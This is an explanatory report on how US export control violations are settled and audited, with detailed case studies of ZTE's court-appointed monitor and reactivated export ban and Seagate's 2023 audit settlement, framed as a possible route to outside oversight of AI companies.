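# Export control settlements and their audits as a route to oversight of AI companies

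## How US export controls work and how violations are settled

Export controls are laws that limit which goods, software and technical know-how may leave a country and who may have them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on civilian goods that also have military uses, such as advanced computer chips. When BIS accuses a company of breaking the rules, they often settle. The company pays a penalty and sometimes also agrees to audits, regular reports or, more rarely, an outside monitor.

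AI developers and cloud providers now handle much of what BIS controls, so the settlement of an export violation might put an outside examiner inside an AI company. Whether it can depends on what BIS can demand and who conducts the audit, because "audit" in these settlements often means a review by the company's own staff.

### What needs a licence

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR cover physical goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The reasons for control include national security, nuclear non-proliferation, crime control and regional stability (BIS, 2023). Sensitive items are on the Commerce Control List. Other items subject to the EAR are labelled EAR99, and most customers in most countries can buy them without a licence.

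Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 uses all four factors. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced computing items now need a licence for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries, with an exception for qualifying customers that have a US headquarters or parent. Such items also need a licence if they are going into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China.

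The term "export" covers sending software abroad or offering it for download there, as well as shipping goods. BIS has long made an exception for software that stays on a US server while foreigners use it remotely, provided they receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the November rule narrows this exception without abolishing it.

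An export can happen inside the United States. If a company there releases controlled technology or source code to an employee who is a foreign national and not a permanent US resident, BIS treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A company that recruits researchers worldwide may therefore need a licence before giving some of them access to a code repository, but only if the code or technology in it requires a licence for the country concerned.

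Officials from several departments can add an organisation to the Entity List if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so (BIS, *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*). Exporters need a licence to send most listed organisations even an EAR99 item, and BIS usually refuses it. In September 2025 BIS extended the controls to affiliates of certain listed organisations, but it soon suspended the change, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. For now, the controls do not automatically apply to a separate subsidiary that is not itself on the list.

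The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. The version that BIS wrote in August 2020 for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, applies if the exporter knows that a listed Huawei company is a party to the deal, and if the factory that made the item, or a major component of that factory, is itself a direct product of specified US technology or software. A product can therefore be covered even if its only link to the United States is that the machine that made it was built with US technology. As *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) points out, a company can face US criminal jurisdiction without a factory, an employee or any exports in the United States.

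BIS can also impose a licence requirement quickly, and on a single company, by sending an "is informed" letter. BIS uses the letter to tell the company that a particular export now needs a licence, without changing any general rule. According to the research firm Kharon, BIS sent one to the equipment maker Applied Materials in September 2020, covering certain sales to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. In May 2025 BIS used such letters to restrict sales to China by the main suppliers of chip-design software, and it withdrew the requirements in July. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that BIS treats a breach of such a letter like a breach of any other licence requirement.

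### Civil and criminal cases

A violation can lead to a civil case, a criminal case or both. BIS brings the civil cases. It can refer a case to the Justice Department, but BIS's *Part 766*, the procedural chapter of the EAR, states explicitly that it cannot prosecute.

The two tracks differ most in what the government must show about the company's state of mind. Under *Part 764*, BIS's chapter on violations and sanctions, the basic charge of engaging in prohibited conduct doesn't require proof that anyone knew of the violation. An honest mistake is still a violation, though it may reduce the penalty. Other charges require proof of knowledge. In 2025, BIS brought both kinds against Cadence, a maker of chip-design software. The knowledge charges covered 56 sales and loans to a customer that was an alias of a listed university, and the basic charge covered software downloads that were available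 to three listed customers because of gaps in Cadence's systems.

The EAR define "knowledge" more broadly than ordinary speech does. Knowledge of a circumstance includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded facts they knew or wilfully avoided learning them. A sales manager who sees strong signs that a customer is a front and deliberately doesn't ask probably has knowledge in this sense.

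In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

After a conviction, the sentencing judge can put a company on probation and attach conditions. Some companies now avoid that stage. Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reported that in June 2026 the German company Bosch became the first to escape prosecution under a new Justice Department enforcement policy, after it cooperated and agreed to pay $36 million over exports to Huawei. Extreme Networks reached what prosecutors called the first "near-miss" agreement under the department's corporate enforcement policy, according to MLex's *Extreme Networks gets first US 'near-miss' deal in illicit Russia exports case*. Without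 a conviction, any outside scrutiny has to come from what the company agrees with prosecutors or with BIS.

### From first disclosure to final order

A civil case usually starts when BIS's Office of Export Enforcement opens an investigation and subpoenas the company's records, or when the company reports itself. A voluntary disclosure earns credit only if senior management authorised it and the company made it before the government had learned of the matter from another source and begun an inquiry. For a significant violation, the company must submit a full account within 180 days of first notifying BIS. If a company finds a significant violation and deliberately doesn't disclose it, BIS counts that against the company. Even after a disclosure, BIS can refer the case to prosecutors.

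The enforcement office may then drop the matter, send a warning letter or seek sanctions. If it seeks sanctions, it can prepare a proposed charging letter, in effect a draft complaint that sets out the alleged violations and the facts behind them. The company can respond, and the two sides can negotiate before BIS files anything.

If the parties agree to settle, the settlement agreement and a draft order go to the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Enforcement under section 766.18 of the EAR (15 CFR 766.18). If the Assistant Secretary approves, he or she issues the order without needing a judge to act, and nobody can appeal or reopen the case. If not, the case continues as though there had been no proposal.

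The procedure gives companies good reason to settle early. When a case settles before filing, BIS generally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction. If talks fail, BIS can bring every available charge, and later settlements usually carry higher penalties. A company that contests the charges can have a hearing before an administrative law judge, but in most export cases the judge only recommends a decision, which the Under Secretary who heads BIS can affirm, change or vacate. The company can seek court review only after the Under Secretary has ruled.

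When a case settles before formal charges, the official record is public and consists of the proposed charging letter, the settlement agreement and the order. Audit reports come later and are not part of that record, so an outsider can read that BIS required an audit but will not normally learn what the auditor found.

### Fines, denial orders and the basis for audits

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so the fixed sum matters only for transactions worth less than about $187,000. The fixed sum was still the 2025 figure in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. Vought (2026), the White House budget director, told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to leave penalties unchanged because a government shutdown had prevented statisticians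 from producing the price data for the calculation.

BIS's settlement guidelines start from a base amount, which depends on whether the case is "egregious" (particularly serious) and whether the company disclosed it. For a single sale worth $10 million, the ceilings on the base amount work out as follows:

| | Company disclosed the violation | BIS learned of it another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the transaction value: $5 million | The transaction value: $10 million |
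| Egregious | Half the statutory maximum: $10 million | The statutory maximum: $20 million |

The office then adjusts the amount for factors such as the involvement of managers, the harm to national security, the quality of the compliance programme and the chance that BIS would have granted a licence. If no invoice shows what a transaction was worth, the office may use the item's market value or the company's gain, which could matter when a file was copied without payment.

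A House bill, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, would raise these ceilings, lifting the fixed sum in the statute from $300,000 (before inflation adjustments) to $1.2 million and the multiple from two to four times the transaction value. A committee approved it 44 to 0 in April 2026, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket, and a Senate bill with the same aim followed in June. Penalties are already rising while government training and outreach have slowed, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

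For some companies, a denial order matters more than a fine. It bars a company from exporting items covered by the EAR, from receiving them, or both. A foreign manufacturer that depends on American parts may suffer more from losing those parts than from losing sales. BIS can impose a denial order as a sanction, or for up to ten years after a conviction. To prevent an imminent violation, it can also issue a temporary order without a hearing, for up to 180 days at a time.

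In a settlement, BIS can suspend the denial order so that it takes effect only if the company breaks the terms. To activate it, BIS applies to the official who signed the order and shows a breach. The company gets notice, but that official decides how much opportunity it has to respond. If the settlement requires an audit, a company that skips it risks an export ban, which gives the audit clause much of its force.

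The power to require audits comes from BIS's own settlement guidance, Supplement No. 1 to Part 766, which is a weaker legal basis than the statute. The statute's civil sanctions are a fine, the revocation of a licence and a ban on exporting, as quoted in a BIS rule that Publicnow reposted. Under the guidance, the enforcement office may in "appropriate cases" require training, other compliance measures and "internal or independent audits by a qualified outside person" as part of a settlement agreement. The company therefore has to consent, though it does so under the threat of larger penalties. If it contests the case and loses, the closest equivalent to an agreed audit is a sanction that the judge or the Under Secretary suspends on conditions.

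The guidance does not reserve outside auditors for the worst cases or say when an internal audit is enough. BIS can also intervene in how a company runs its compliance when violations are less serious. If violations are not egregious and did no serious harm to national security, but deserve more than a warning, the office may seek a suspended denial order with training and compliance requirements instead of a fine.

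### Four degrees of scrutiny

Settlements vary widely in how much they let the government see inside a company, but the examination normally concerns whether the company follows the export rules. The examiner looks at what the company sent to whom, under which licence, and how it checked its customers. This remit gives the examiner no general authority to test whether an AI model is safe.

In the lightest form, self-reporting, the company tells the government about violations it finds and may also have to describe its compliance programme in a regular report. The government learns only what the company looks for and chooses to report, although a false or misleading statement to BIS is itself a violation of the EAR.

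When a settlement requires an internal audit, the company must carry out a scheduled review of its export compliance over a set period, whether or not it suspects a problem, and send BIS the results. Its own staff may do the work, as in Cadence's 2025 settlement, which required two such audits. This is a weakness because the reviewers are judging their own employer.

In an external audit, an unaffiliated third party carries out the same review. Seagate, a hard drive maker, had to hire an outsider for one of the three audits in its 2023 settlement. This is the first degree at which an outsider examines the company's records, but the work is short and ends with a report on the period set in the order. If the company also selects and pays the auditor, the auditor is only partly independent.

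A compliance monitor is an independent person who oversees a company for a set term, often years, and reports to the court or the government. Unlike a single audit, a monitor can check whether the company acts on earlier criticism. Most monitors are appointed in criminal cases, where a judge can make one a condition of probation or prosecutors can write one into an agreement. BIS's guidance does not mention monitors by name, but its phrase "other compliance measures" is probably broad enough to include one if the company agrees.

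## ZTE, 2017 to 2022: a court-appointed monitor and a reactivated export ban

ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker based in Shenzhen, broke US export rules for six years and lied to investigators. In 2017 it pleaded guilty, and a federal judge appointed a monitor. A year later BIS activated a suspended denial order, which halted ZTE's main operations within a month. The ban ended after the President intervened, and ZTE then had to accept a second overseer selected by BIS. Few cases offer as much evidence on what outside monitors can achieve inside an unwilling company, or on whether the government will impose a penalty it suspended in a settlement.

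### Shipments to Iran and the cover-up

From January 2010 to January 2016, ZTE shipped about $32 million of US-origin items to Iran without licences, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*. The items mattered more than their price suggests because ZTE had contracted to build two Iranian phone networks that depended on American components. According to the charging letter attached to BIS's *Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation and ZTE Kangxun Telecommunications Ltd*, one contract had a stated value of $130 million, and the first purchase order under the other came to about $165 million.

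ZTE first planned to buy and ship the American equipment through Beijing 8 Star, a company that two of its employees had founded. Suppliers were reluctant to deal with a firm with no trading record, so ZTE shipped most of the equipment itself, with the American parts packed among other goods. Its managers knew the law. In September 2011 the chief executive and three other executives signed a legal department report warning of large fines, prison terms for managers and a ban on buying US products.

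After Reuters reported on the trade in March 2012 and BIS subpoenaed ZTE's US affiliate, ZTE suspended the shipments. By July 2014 it had resumed them through another Chinese company. Meanwhile, ZTE told its outside lawyers that the trade had ended, and they gave investigators the same assurance.

The lawyers had hired an outside forensic accounting firm to examine ZTE's sales. In early 2016 ZTE assigned a team of 13 employees to remove the later Iranian sales from its databases, gave the accountants the falsified version and deleted the team's emails every day. An export audit could fail in the same way if the auditor relies on records that the company can edit.

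BIS put ZTE on the Entity List on 8 March 2016. According to the Benton Institute's *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S., Plead Guilty in Iran Sanctions*, US authorities said that losing American parts brought the company to negotiate. The dates fit that account, since ZTE began to correct its false statements through its lawyers on 6 April. BIS suspended the restrictions during the talks.

### The 2017 plea and its audit terms

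In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to conspiring to export unlawfully, obstructing justice and making a false statement. At the same time it settled with BIS and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers sanctions. ZTE admitted all 380 violations that BIS had alleged: one conspiracy, 283 dealings in equipment bound for North Korea and 96 acts of evasion.

ZTE paid $892 million: $430 million in a criminal fine and forfeiture, $361 million to BIS and $101 million to the Treasury. BIS suspended another $300 million of its penalty for seven years and also suspended a seven-year denial order. The terms of the suspension included audits and truthful answers to BIS's questions.

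The settlement required outside auditors to produce six annual audit reports. The monitor in the criminal case would also serve as BIS's auditor for the first three. For the rest, ZTE would propose three unaffiliated consultants with expertise in export law, and BIS could reject them. ZTE could not claim legal privilege over the auditor's work, and it could not employ the auditor for two years afterwards.

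The terms also limited ZTE's ability to withhold possible violations from BIS. An auditor who found credible evidence of an unreported and potentially unlawful transaction could report it directly to BIS or tell ZTE's chief lawyer, who then had to inform BIS. If ZTE did not inform BIS within 14 business days, the auditor had to.

ZTE and the prosecutors had agreed on a monitor, but Judge Ed Kinkeade of the federal court in Dallas rejected their choice. In *ZTE Update*, Monahan, Snyder and colleagues (2017) explain that Kinkeade appointed James Stanton, a former Texas state judge, and required him to report to the court. The court would write the monitor's work plan and settle any disputes, and the Justice Department would no longer review the plan.

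This made the monitor independent of both sides, though not obviously an expert in export controls. A Reuters report carried by VOA, *US Commerce's Ross Picks ZTE Monitor After Rejecting 'Never Trump' Lawyer*, described Stanton as a lawyer whose cases had included personal injury. He hired two specialist firms in June, and they left in late August after clashing with him over his approach. One unnamed source in a Reuters report in The Express Tribune said Stanton had at first restricted the firms' access to ZTE's documents and officials. By 2022 his team included former government investigators and export specialists.

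### The false letters about discipline

ZTE had sent the US government two letters about the employees behind the violations, the first in November 2016, during the investigation, and the second in July 2017, four months after the settlement took effect. Across the two letters, ZTE identified 39 people it said it had disciplined or would discipline, through measures such as reprimands and reduced bonuses.

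On 2 February 2018 BIS asked ZTE for a status report on everyone named in the letters, including their current positions, pay and bonuses. On 6 March ZTE admitted by telephone that it had made false statements. It had not issued the reprimands until about a month after BIS asked, and all but one of the employees concerned had received their 2016 bonuses. BIS gives this account in its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*.

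In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *United States of America v. ZTE Corporation* (2022), Kinkeade later wrote that the monitor's team had caught ZTE failing to dismiss senior leaders and deny them bonuses. BIS's order mentions only BIS's own request. Both accounts could be true, since BIS received the monitor's first audit report in January 2018, a few weeks before it questioned ZTE. But the report is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it prompted the request.

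BIS notified ZTE on 13 March that it proposed to activate the suspended sanctions, and ZTE replied three days later. The company conceded that the statements were false but argued that it could not have meant to deceive anyone, because it would not have risked a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" to avoid sending reprimands and cutting some bonuses. It asked BIS to wait for an internal investigation.

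BIS refused because the statements were false whatever the reasons for them, and because ZTE had taken irrational risks before. It also considered collecting only the suspended $300 million, but reasoned that this was unlikely to make ZTE truthful when paying $892 million had not. On 15 April 2018 it activated the full denial order, to run until 13 March 2025.

BIS could act this quickly because a false letter about staff discipline itself breached the terms, so BIS did not need to prove a new illegal shipment. According to the law firm MassPoint's *Government Professionals (Staff) Recommended a Lesser Monetary Penalty*, government staff had favoured a milder, financial penalty.

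### The ban and the President's intervention

The order cut ZTE off from US exports and barred other companies from servicing the American equipment it already had. On 9 May, 24 days after the order, ZTE announced that its major operating activities had ceased.

Four days later President Trump announced that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business. "Too many jobs in China lost," he wrote, and said he had told the Commerce Department to get it done. The law firm Thompson Hine (2018) notes that he acted against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials. The ban had by then caused friction in trade talks with China.

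The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and ZTE signed a replacement settlement on 7 June. The *Superseding Settlement Agreement* set the civil penalty at $1.761 billion, including the $361 million ZTE had paid in 2017. ZTE had to pay another $1 billion and place $400 million in escrow at a US bank for ten years. It gets the escrow money back if it keeps to the terms. Across the two rounds of settlements, ZTE paid about $1.89 billion outright, with $400 million more at risk.

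The agreement also required ZTE to replace the boards of both companies in the case within 30 days and, by the same deadline, dismiss every leader at or above the rank of senior vice president, along with any other executive responsible for the misconduct. ZTE had to accept a new ten-year suspended denial order, nine audits instead of six, and a "special compliance coordinator" whom BIS would select. It also gave up any right to appeal if BIS activated the ban again.

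Some members of Congress thought this too lenient. The Senate prepared to vote on a defence bill amendment that would have blocked the settlement, Reuters reported in The Express Tribune. But in July Trump reached a deal with lawmakers who had planned to undo the settlement, according to The Washington Times (2018). BIS lifted the ban on 13 July, 89 days into a term of nearly seven years, once ZTE had paid the $1 billion and funded the escrow account, according to the *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018).

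ZTE's new terms were much harsher than those of 2017 but far milder than the export ban BIS had already imposed, which ZTE expected to put it out of business. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion* (2018) called the new terms the strictest ever imposed in such a case. *The strange case of US v. ZTE*, a journal article, concludes that the President's intervention weakened the enforcement of US sanctions, though the ban also exposed how heavily Chinese manufacturers relied on American suppliers.

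### Two overseers

The Commerce Department wanted its own overseer partly because it did not control Stanton. Reuters' sources said a key reason was to have a qualified person police ZTE and report directly to the department and the company.

BIS was supposed to select the coordinator within 30 days of the June order, but the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) did not announce the selection of Roscoe Howard, a former federal prosecutor, until August. According to Reuters' sources, the department had first offered the post to Peter Lichtenbaum, a former Commerce official responsible for export administration. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross withdrew the offer two days later, after learning that Lichtenbaum had signed a 2016 letter calling Trump unqualified to be president. Having the government select the coordinator prevented ZTE from choosing its own overseer but allowed politics to influence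 the choice.

In October 2018 Kinkeade found that ZTE had violated its probation by lying to the monitor and the government, and he extended the probation by two years. He also brought the monitor's powers into line with the coordinator's, according to Strumpf (2018), in *U.S. Judge Orders China's ZTE to Two More Years of Monitoring*. (His 2022 order adds that the court imposed the suspended $300 million at this point, which doesn't match BIS's 2018 agreement. That agreement replaced the 2017 terms and suspended $400 million instead.)

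From then on the two overseers did overlapping work under different authorities:

| | The court's monitor | BIS's coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | Judge Kinkeade | BIS |
| Whom they reported to | The court | BIS and, equally, ZTE's chief executive and board |
| Who settled disputes with ZTE | The court | BIS |
| What they could examine | Export compliance at ZTE and the businesses it controlled worldwide | All staff, records, systems, facilities and technical information related to export compliance |
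| Term | Three years, extended to five; ended March 2022 | Ten years, to June 2028 |

The coordinator's powers are defined in more detail than any others in the case. ZTE pays for the coordinator and for a staff that BIS and ZTE expected to number at least six. The coordinator reports quarterly in the first year and at least twice a year after that. When the monitor's term ended, the coordinator took over the six remaining audits. If ZTE objects that a request is too burdensome and cannot reach agreement with the coordinator, BIS makes the final decision.

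ZTE also agreed not to invoke legal privilege over compliance material that the coordinator seeks. But when BIS asks for information directly, ZTE may withhold documents under legal privilege or as Chinese state secrets, although it must list what it is withholding and, for state secrets, ask the Chinese government to allow their release.

Even this access is limited to export compliance. The agreement does not require an opinion on whether ZTE's products are secure or on what its networks are used for, although one of the Iranian contracts included a surveillance function.

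### The dispute over probation

Judge Kinkeade thought monitoring had worked for a time. After the 2018 violation, ZTE cooperated better, and the monitor could audit businesses across its worldwide network. The company had almost no compliance programme when it pleaded guilty. By 2022 the parent company and every subsidiary it controlled had one, although Kinkeade called the programmes' true effectiveness "questionable".

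In March 2021 a grand jury in Georgia indicted Jianjun Yu, the former director of a ZTE laboratory in New Jersey, for conspiracy to commit visa fraud between 2014 and 2018. Prosecutors alleged that he had brought Chinese researchers to the United States on visas that required them to work at Georgia Tech, but that they worked in his laboratory instead. ZTE was not charged, according to Fox Business' *China's ZTE exits probation after US court ruling*. But ZTE had promised in its plea agreement that neither it nor its subsidiaries would commit a felony during probation, and it did not tell the court about the case.

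Around the same time, ZTE's cooperation with the monitor declined. The monitor raised three other possible grounds for revoking probation: ZTE had not set up compliance programmes at every subsidiary and affiliate, had failed to correct inappropriate exports of controlled items, and relied on untested or flawed computer systems to control its exports.

These concerns were much closer to the original offence than the visa case, but the court never ruled on them. At a hearing in February 2022, the Justice Department said it was not in a position to establish the violations, partly because this area of law was complicated. It said the coordinator was the right person to review them. The monitor could report a problem to the judge, but the judge relied on prosecutors to bring the evidence.

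At a hearing on the remaining visa allegations on 14 March, an FBI agent presented door records showing that the researchers had rarely or never entered the Georgia Tech laboratory, and leases for apartments ZTE had paid for near the New Jersey laboratory. ZTE argued that a parent company was not responsible for its subsidiary's acts. Kinkeade rejected this because the plea agreement explicitly covered subsidiaries and the parent in China had reviewed and funded the spending.

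On 22 March the judge found the allegations true but declined to revoke ZTE's probation, which then ended. Some later summaries, including Torres (2022), *ZTE's Court-Appointed Monitorship Comes to a Close*, wrongly report that the judge found no violation, but his order held ZTE legally responsible for the director's part in the fraud.

Kinkeade gave weight to ZTE's new management, its improved compliance and the monitor's work. He also doubted that he could punish the company further. ZTE had already served five years of probation, the maximum for a felony, and paid the maximum fine. It was an open legal question whether he could revoke probation and sentence the company again. He complained that this gave a company little reason to cooperate, and said he had seen some of that attitude in ZTE during the final year.

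He summed up ZTE's record of compliance in one word, "sometimes". Six days later, Senator Marco Rubio quoted it in a letter to the Commerce and Justice Departments to argue that ZTE had shown no serious commitment to reform (Rubio, 2022).

### Whether the threat was credible

ZTE changed its behaviour most when it had lost access to American parts or was about to. It began correcting its lies within weeks of the 2016 listing, and after the 2018 ban it paid $1 billion and replaced its leadership. The ban was so damaging because ZTE could not readily replace American parts such as Qualcomm's phone processors. The same order would do less harm to a company with other suppliers.

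The threat of a ban affected ZTE's behavior much less than the ban itself. ZTE sent the second false letter four months into a settlement that put its survival at stake. In 2021 it became less cooperative again, although it risked another denial order and $400 million. ZTE may have learned from 2018 that a ban might not last, but the court's loss of leverage as probation ran out explains the timing at least as well.

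A sanction that can destroy a large company is hard to use for ordinary lapses. It harms suppliers and workers who did nothing wrong, and in this case it became a bargaining point with a foreign government. The 2018 agreement partly addresses this by giving BIS a penalty it could plausibly use for a smaller breach. BIS can now take all or part of the escrow money, whereas under the 2017 terms the suspended $300 million would have fallen due in full.

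BIS may already have had grounds to impose the suspended ban. The 2018 agreement suspended both a monetary penalty and the ban on the condition that ZTE comply with its plea agreement, and Kinkeade found that ZTE was responsible for a felony committed partly during probation. But most of that conduct predated the new management, and BIS has discretion over whether to act.

### The coordinator after 2022

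Kinkeade left the unfinished work to Justice Department investigations and to the coordinator, whose term he counted as having six years left. BIS's civil oversight outlasted the criminal probation because its term was set by an agreement and was not subject to the five-year limit on probation. Under the settlement, a coordinator should still be serving in December 2026 and continue until June 2028. Howard may no longer hold the post, since a coordinator can resign or be removed by BIS. In either case, ZTE must retain a replacement within 30 days.

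As in other BIS settlements, the audits are not public, and neither are the coordinator's reports. The court kept most of the criminal case under seal and opened the March 2022 hearing only because all the parties agreed. The public knows of the monitor's three concerns because Kinkeade listed them in his order. He also wrote there that the monitor had told him many of the executives ZTE was supposed to have dismissed in 2018 were still involved in its subsidiaries and affiliates, which suggests how much the unpublished reports may contain.

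## Seagate, 2023: three audits, one of them external

Seagate, one of three companies that make hard disk drives, sold to Huawei openly and said in public that it saw no reason to stop, whereas ZTE hid its trade with Iran. In April 2023 Seagate settled with BIS for $300 million and agreed to three audits. Only the first had to be external. An AI company that misread an export rule but did not lie about it could probably expect terms closer to Seagate's than to ZTE's.

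### Sales to Huawei after the competitors stopped

Huawei had been on the Entity List since May 2019. When BIS tightened the controls in August 2020, Seagate's two competitors announced that they had stopped selling hard drives to Huawei. Seagate continued, supplying about 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion, in 429 unlicensed transactions involving listed Huawei companies between 17 August 2020 and 29 September 2021, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters*.

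The decision was public. At a conference on 14 September 2020, a competitor said it saw no way to continue the sales without a licence. Seagate's finance chief said there that the company was still finishing its assessment, but added, "I don't see any particular restriction for us".

Seagate benefited from being the only supplier. Its hard drive revenue from Huawei rose from less than $400 million in 2019 to about $600 million in 2020. In December 2020 the two companies signed a three-year cooperation agreement, in which Seagate promised Huawei its most advanced technology. Seagate could not make enough drives to meet demand, and one of its senior leaders told colleagues that it had cut a US customer's allocation to support China. Between January and September 2021 Seagate approved temporary credit lines for Huawei totalling more than $1 billion, including one for $350 million that it approved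 within minutes.

In March 2021 Huawei agreed to buy at least 5.2 million drives that year. The contract made technical collaboration subject to US Entity List rules "(if applicable)", so whoever drafted it had at least considered that the rules might apply.

### How the rule reached drives made abroad

Seagate had factories in China, Northern Ireland, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand as well as the United States. The foreign direct product rule covered the drives because those factories used machines that were direct products of US technology specified in the rule. Seagate used one supplier's laser inspection system to find pits, bumps and particles on the disks, and another's etching and deposition machines to make the recording heads.

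BIS considers such a machine essential if it is used in any stage of production, and an essential machine counts as a "major component" of the factory. A drive could therefore need a licence because an American-designed machine had checked its disk for defects, even if all the drive's parts were foreign.

Seagate had read the rule as applying only to the last stage of manufacturing. In an October 2022 securities filing, it said it had told BIS that the drives were not subject to the EAR, Export Compliance Daily reported.

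On or about 27 January 2021, the supplier of the etching machines warned Seagate in writing that products made with its equipment could need a licence if they were going to Huawei, and that inspection and testing counted as production. That warning makes it harder to believe that Seagate was honestly misreading the rule when it continued to ship drives for another eight months.

BIS brought all 429 charges under the basic prohibition, which covers honest mistakes, so it didn't have to establish what Seagate had understood. Seagate then gave up its right to a hearing and to court review, so no judge ruled on its interpretation.

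### The penalty and the suspended ban

Seagate must pay the $300 million in twenty quarterly instalments of $15 million, from October 2023 to July 2028. If it misses one, BIS can demand the rest immediately.

BIS called this the largest standalone administrative penalty in its history and estimated that it was more than twice Seagate's net profit on the sales. It set a record mainly because Seagate had sold so much. The penalty was only about 27% of the value of the drives, and the legal maximum was about $2.2 billion. Bosch's 2026 penalty was proportionately larger, at half the value of its sales to Huawei, although Bosch had cooperated with the government (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*).

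Seagate also had to admit the conduct. The law firm Wiggin and Dana (2023) links this to BIS's decision to end settlements in which a company neither admits nor denies the charges. Seagate is not allowed to dispute the allegations in public, and the agreement leaves other government agencies free to bring their own cases over the same sales.

The order imposes a five-year denial order on two Seagate companies, one American and one Singaporean, but suspends it for five years. Seagate's factories depended on equipment covered by the EAR, so putting the denial order into effect could probably halt much of the company's production.

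BIS can activate the ban if Seagate fails to pay in full and on time, or fails to complete and submit the audits on time, but activation is not automatic. The audits' findings alone would not trigger the ban, though BIS could open a new case if an auditor found new violations.

The order also makes Seagate's existing and future export licences conditional on paying the penalty and completing the audits, so BIS could withhold or withdraw a licence over a missed audit without imposing a full ban. After the ZTE case, that may be a more believable threat than a ban.

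The suspension ends in April 2028, after all three audits are due but before the last two payments, which total $30 million. BIS waives the ban then if Seagate has met the terms, but the order does not specify how that works while Seagate still owes money.

### Who audits what

| | First audit | Second audit | Third audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | External | Internal | Internal |
| Years covered | 2021 to 2023, except the transactions BIS had charged | 2024 and 2025 | 2026 |
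| Report due | 1 May 2024 | 1 May 2026 | 1 July 2027 |

Seagate chooses the external auditor. The order requires it to hire an "unaffiliated third-party consultant with expertise in U.S. export control laws", and Seagate's *Form 8-K* (2023), a notice to investors, describes the consultant as "chosen by Seagate". *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate for Export Control Violations* (2023), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that BIS would determine whether the consultant had enough expertise, but the order gives BIS no such role. The order does not define "unaffiliated". Unlike ZTE's terms, it also does not bar the consultant from working for Seagate afterwards.

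All three audits cover only Seagate's compliance with the licence requirements in section 734.9 of the EAR, which contains the foreign direct product rules. The auditors do not have to examine deemed exports, for example, or ordinary shipments from the United States. They must broadly follow a sample audit that BIS publishes in its guidance on compliance programmes.

The results go to BIS's field office in San Jose, California, along with any relevant supporting material. If an audit identifies an actual or potential violation, Seagate must promptly send BIS the export records for it. The order does not require the outside consultant to report anything to BIS directly.

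The timing also limits what the external auditor can see, because only about eight of the 36 months audited came after the settlement. That makes sense if BIS mainly wanted to find earlier sales it had missed, but it makes the audit a poor test of whether Seagate's compliance has improved since. Seagate's own staff may do the audits for 2024 onwards. Nobody has to audit 2027 or early 2028, although the suspended ban remains in place until April 2028.

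### What is public by late 2026

Two of the three audit reports should have reached BIS by now. Neither BIS nor Seagate has published any findings, and the order does not require them to. In its quarterly report for the period to 2 January 2026, Seagate repeated that it had agreed to three audits but did not say whether the external one was finished or what it had found.

Seagate's silence is weak evidence that the first audit went well. The company would normally have to tell shareholders about a problem large enough to threaten the business, but it could report smaller violations to BIS without disclosing them publicly.

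The payments are easier to follow because Seagate has to report its debts. On 2 January 2026 it still owed $165 million, the amount it would owe if it had made the first nine payments on schedule. Four more fell due in 2026. If Seagate made them all, it has paid $195 million and owes $105 million. Seagate's *Fiscal Q4 2026 Highlights*, published in July, still listed timely payments to BIS among the company's expectations.

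Shareholders also sued Seagate over the sales, first in July 2023. They accused it of hiding from investors that the sales broke the export ban, and their claims covered the period from the finance chief's remarks to BIS's order. Seagate maintained that the claims had no merit. In May 2026 the shareholders' lawyers asked a federal judge to give preliminary approval to a $175 million settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Seagate Reaches $175 Million Investor Settlement on Huawei Sales* (2026). The settlement would bring the cost of the Huawei sales to $475 million, more than three times the profit BIS estimated Seagate had made on them. Seagate's admission of the conduct to BIS presumably made the shareholders' claims harder to fight.

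### The memorandum on self-disclosure

On 18 April 2023, the day before he signed the Seagate order, Assistant Secretary Matthew Axelrod issued a memorandum announcing that BIS would count it against a company if it deliberately kept silent about a significant possible violation. Until then, a silent company only missed the penalty reduction for reporting itself. The memorandum's stated aim was to make companies that choose not to disclose "risk incurring concrete costs", as quoted in Thompson Hine's *Commerce Issues Policy Memo to Incentivize More Disclosures of Export Violations* (2023).

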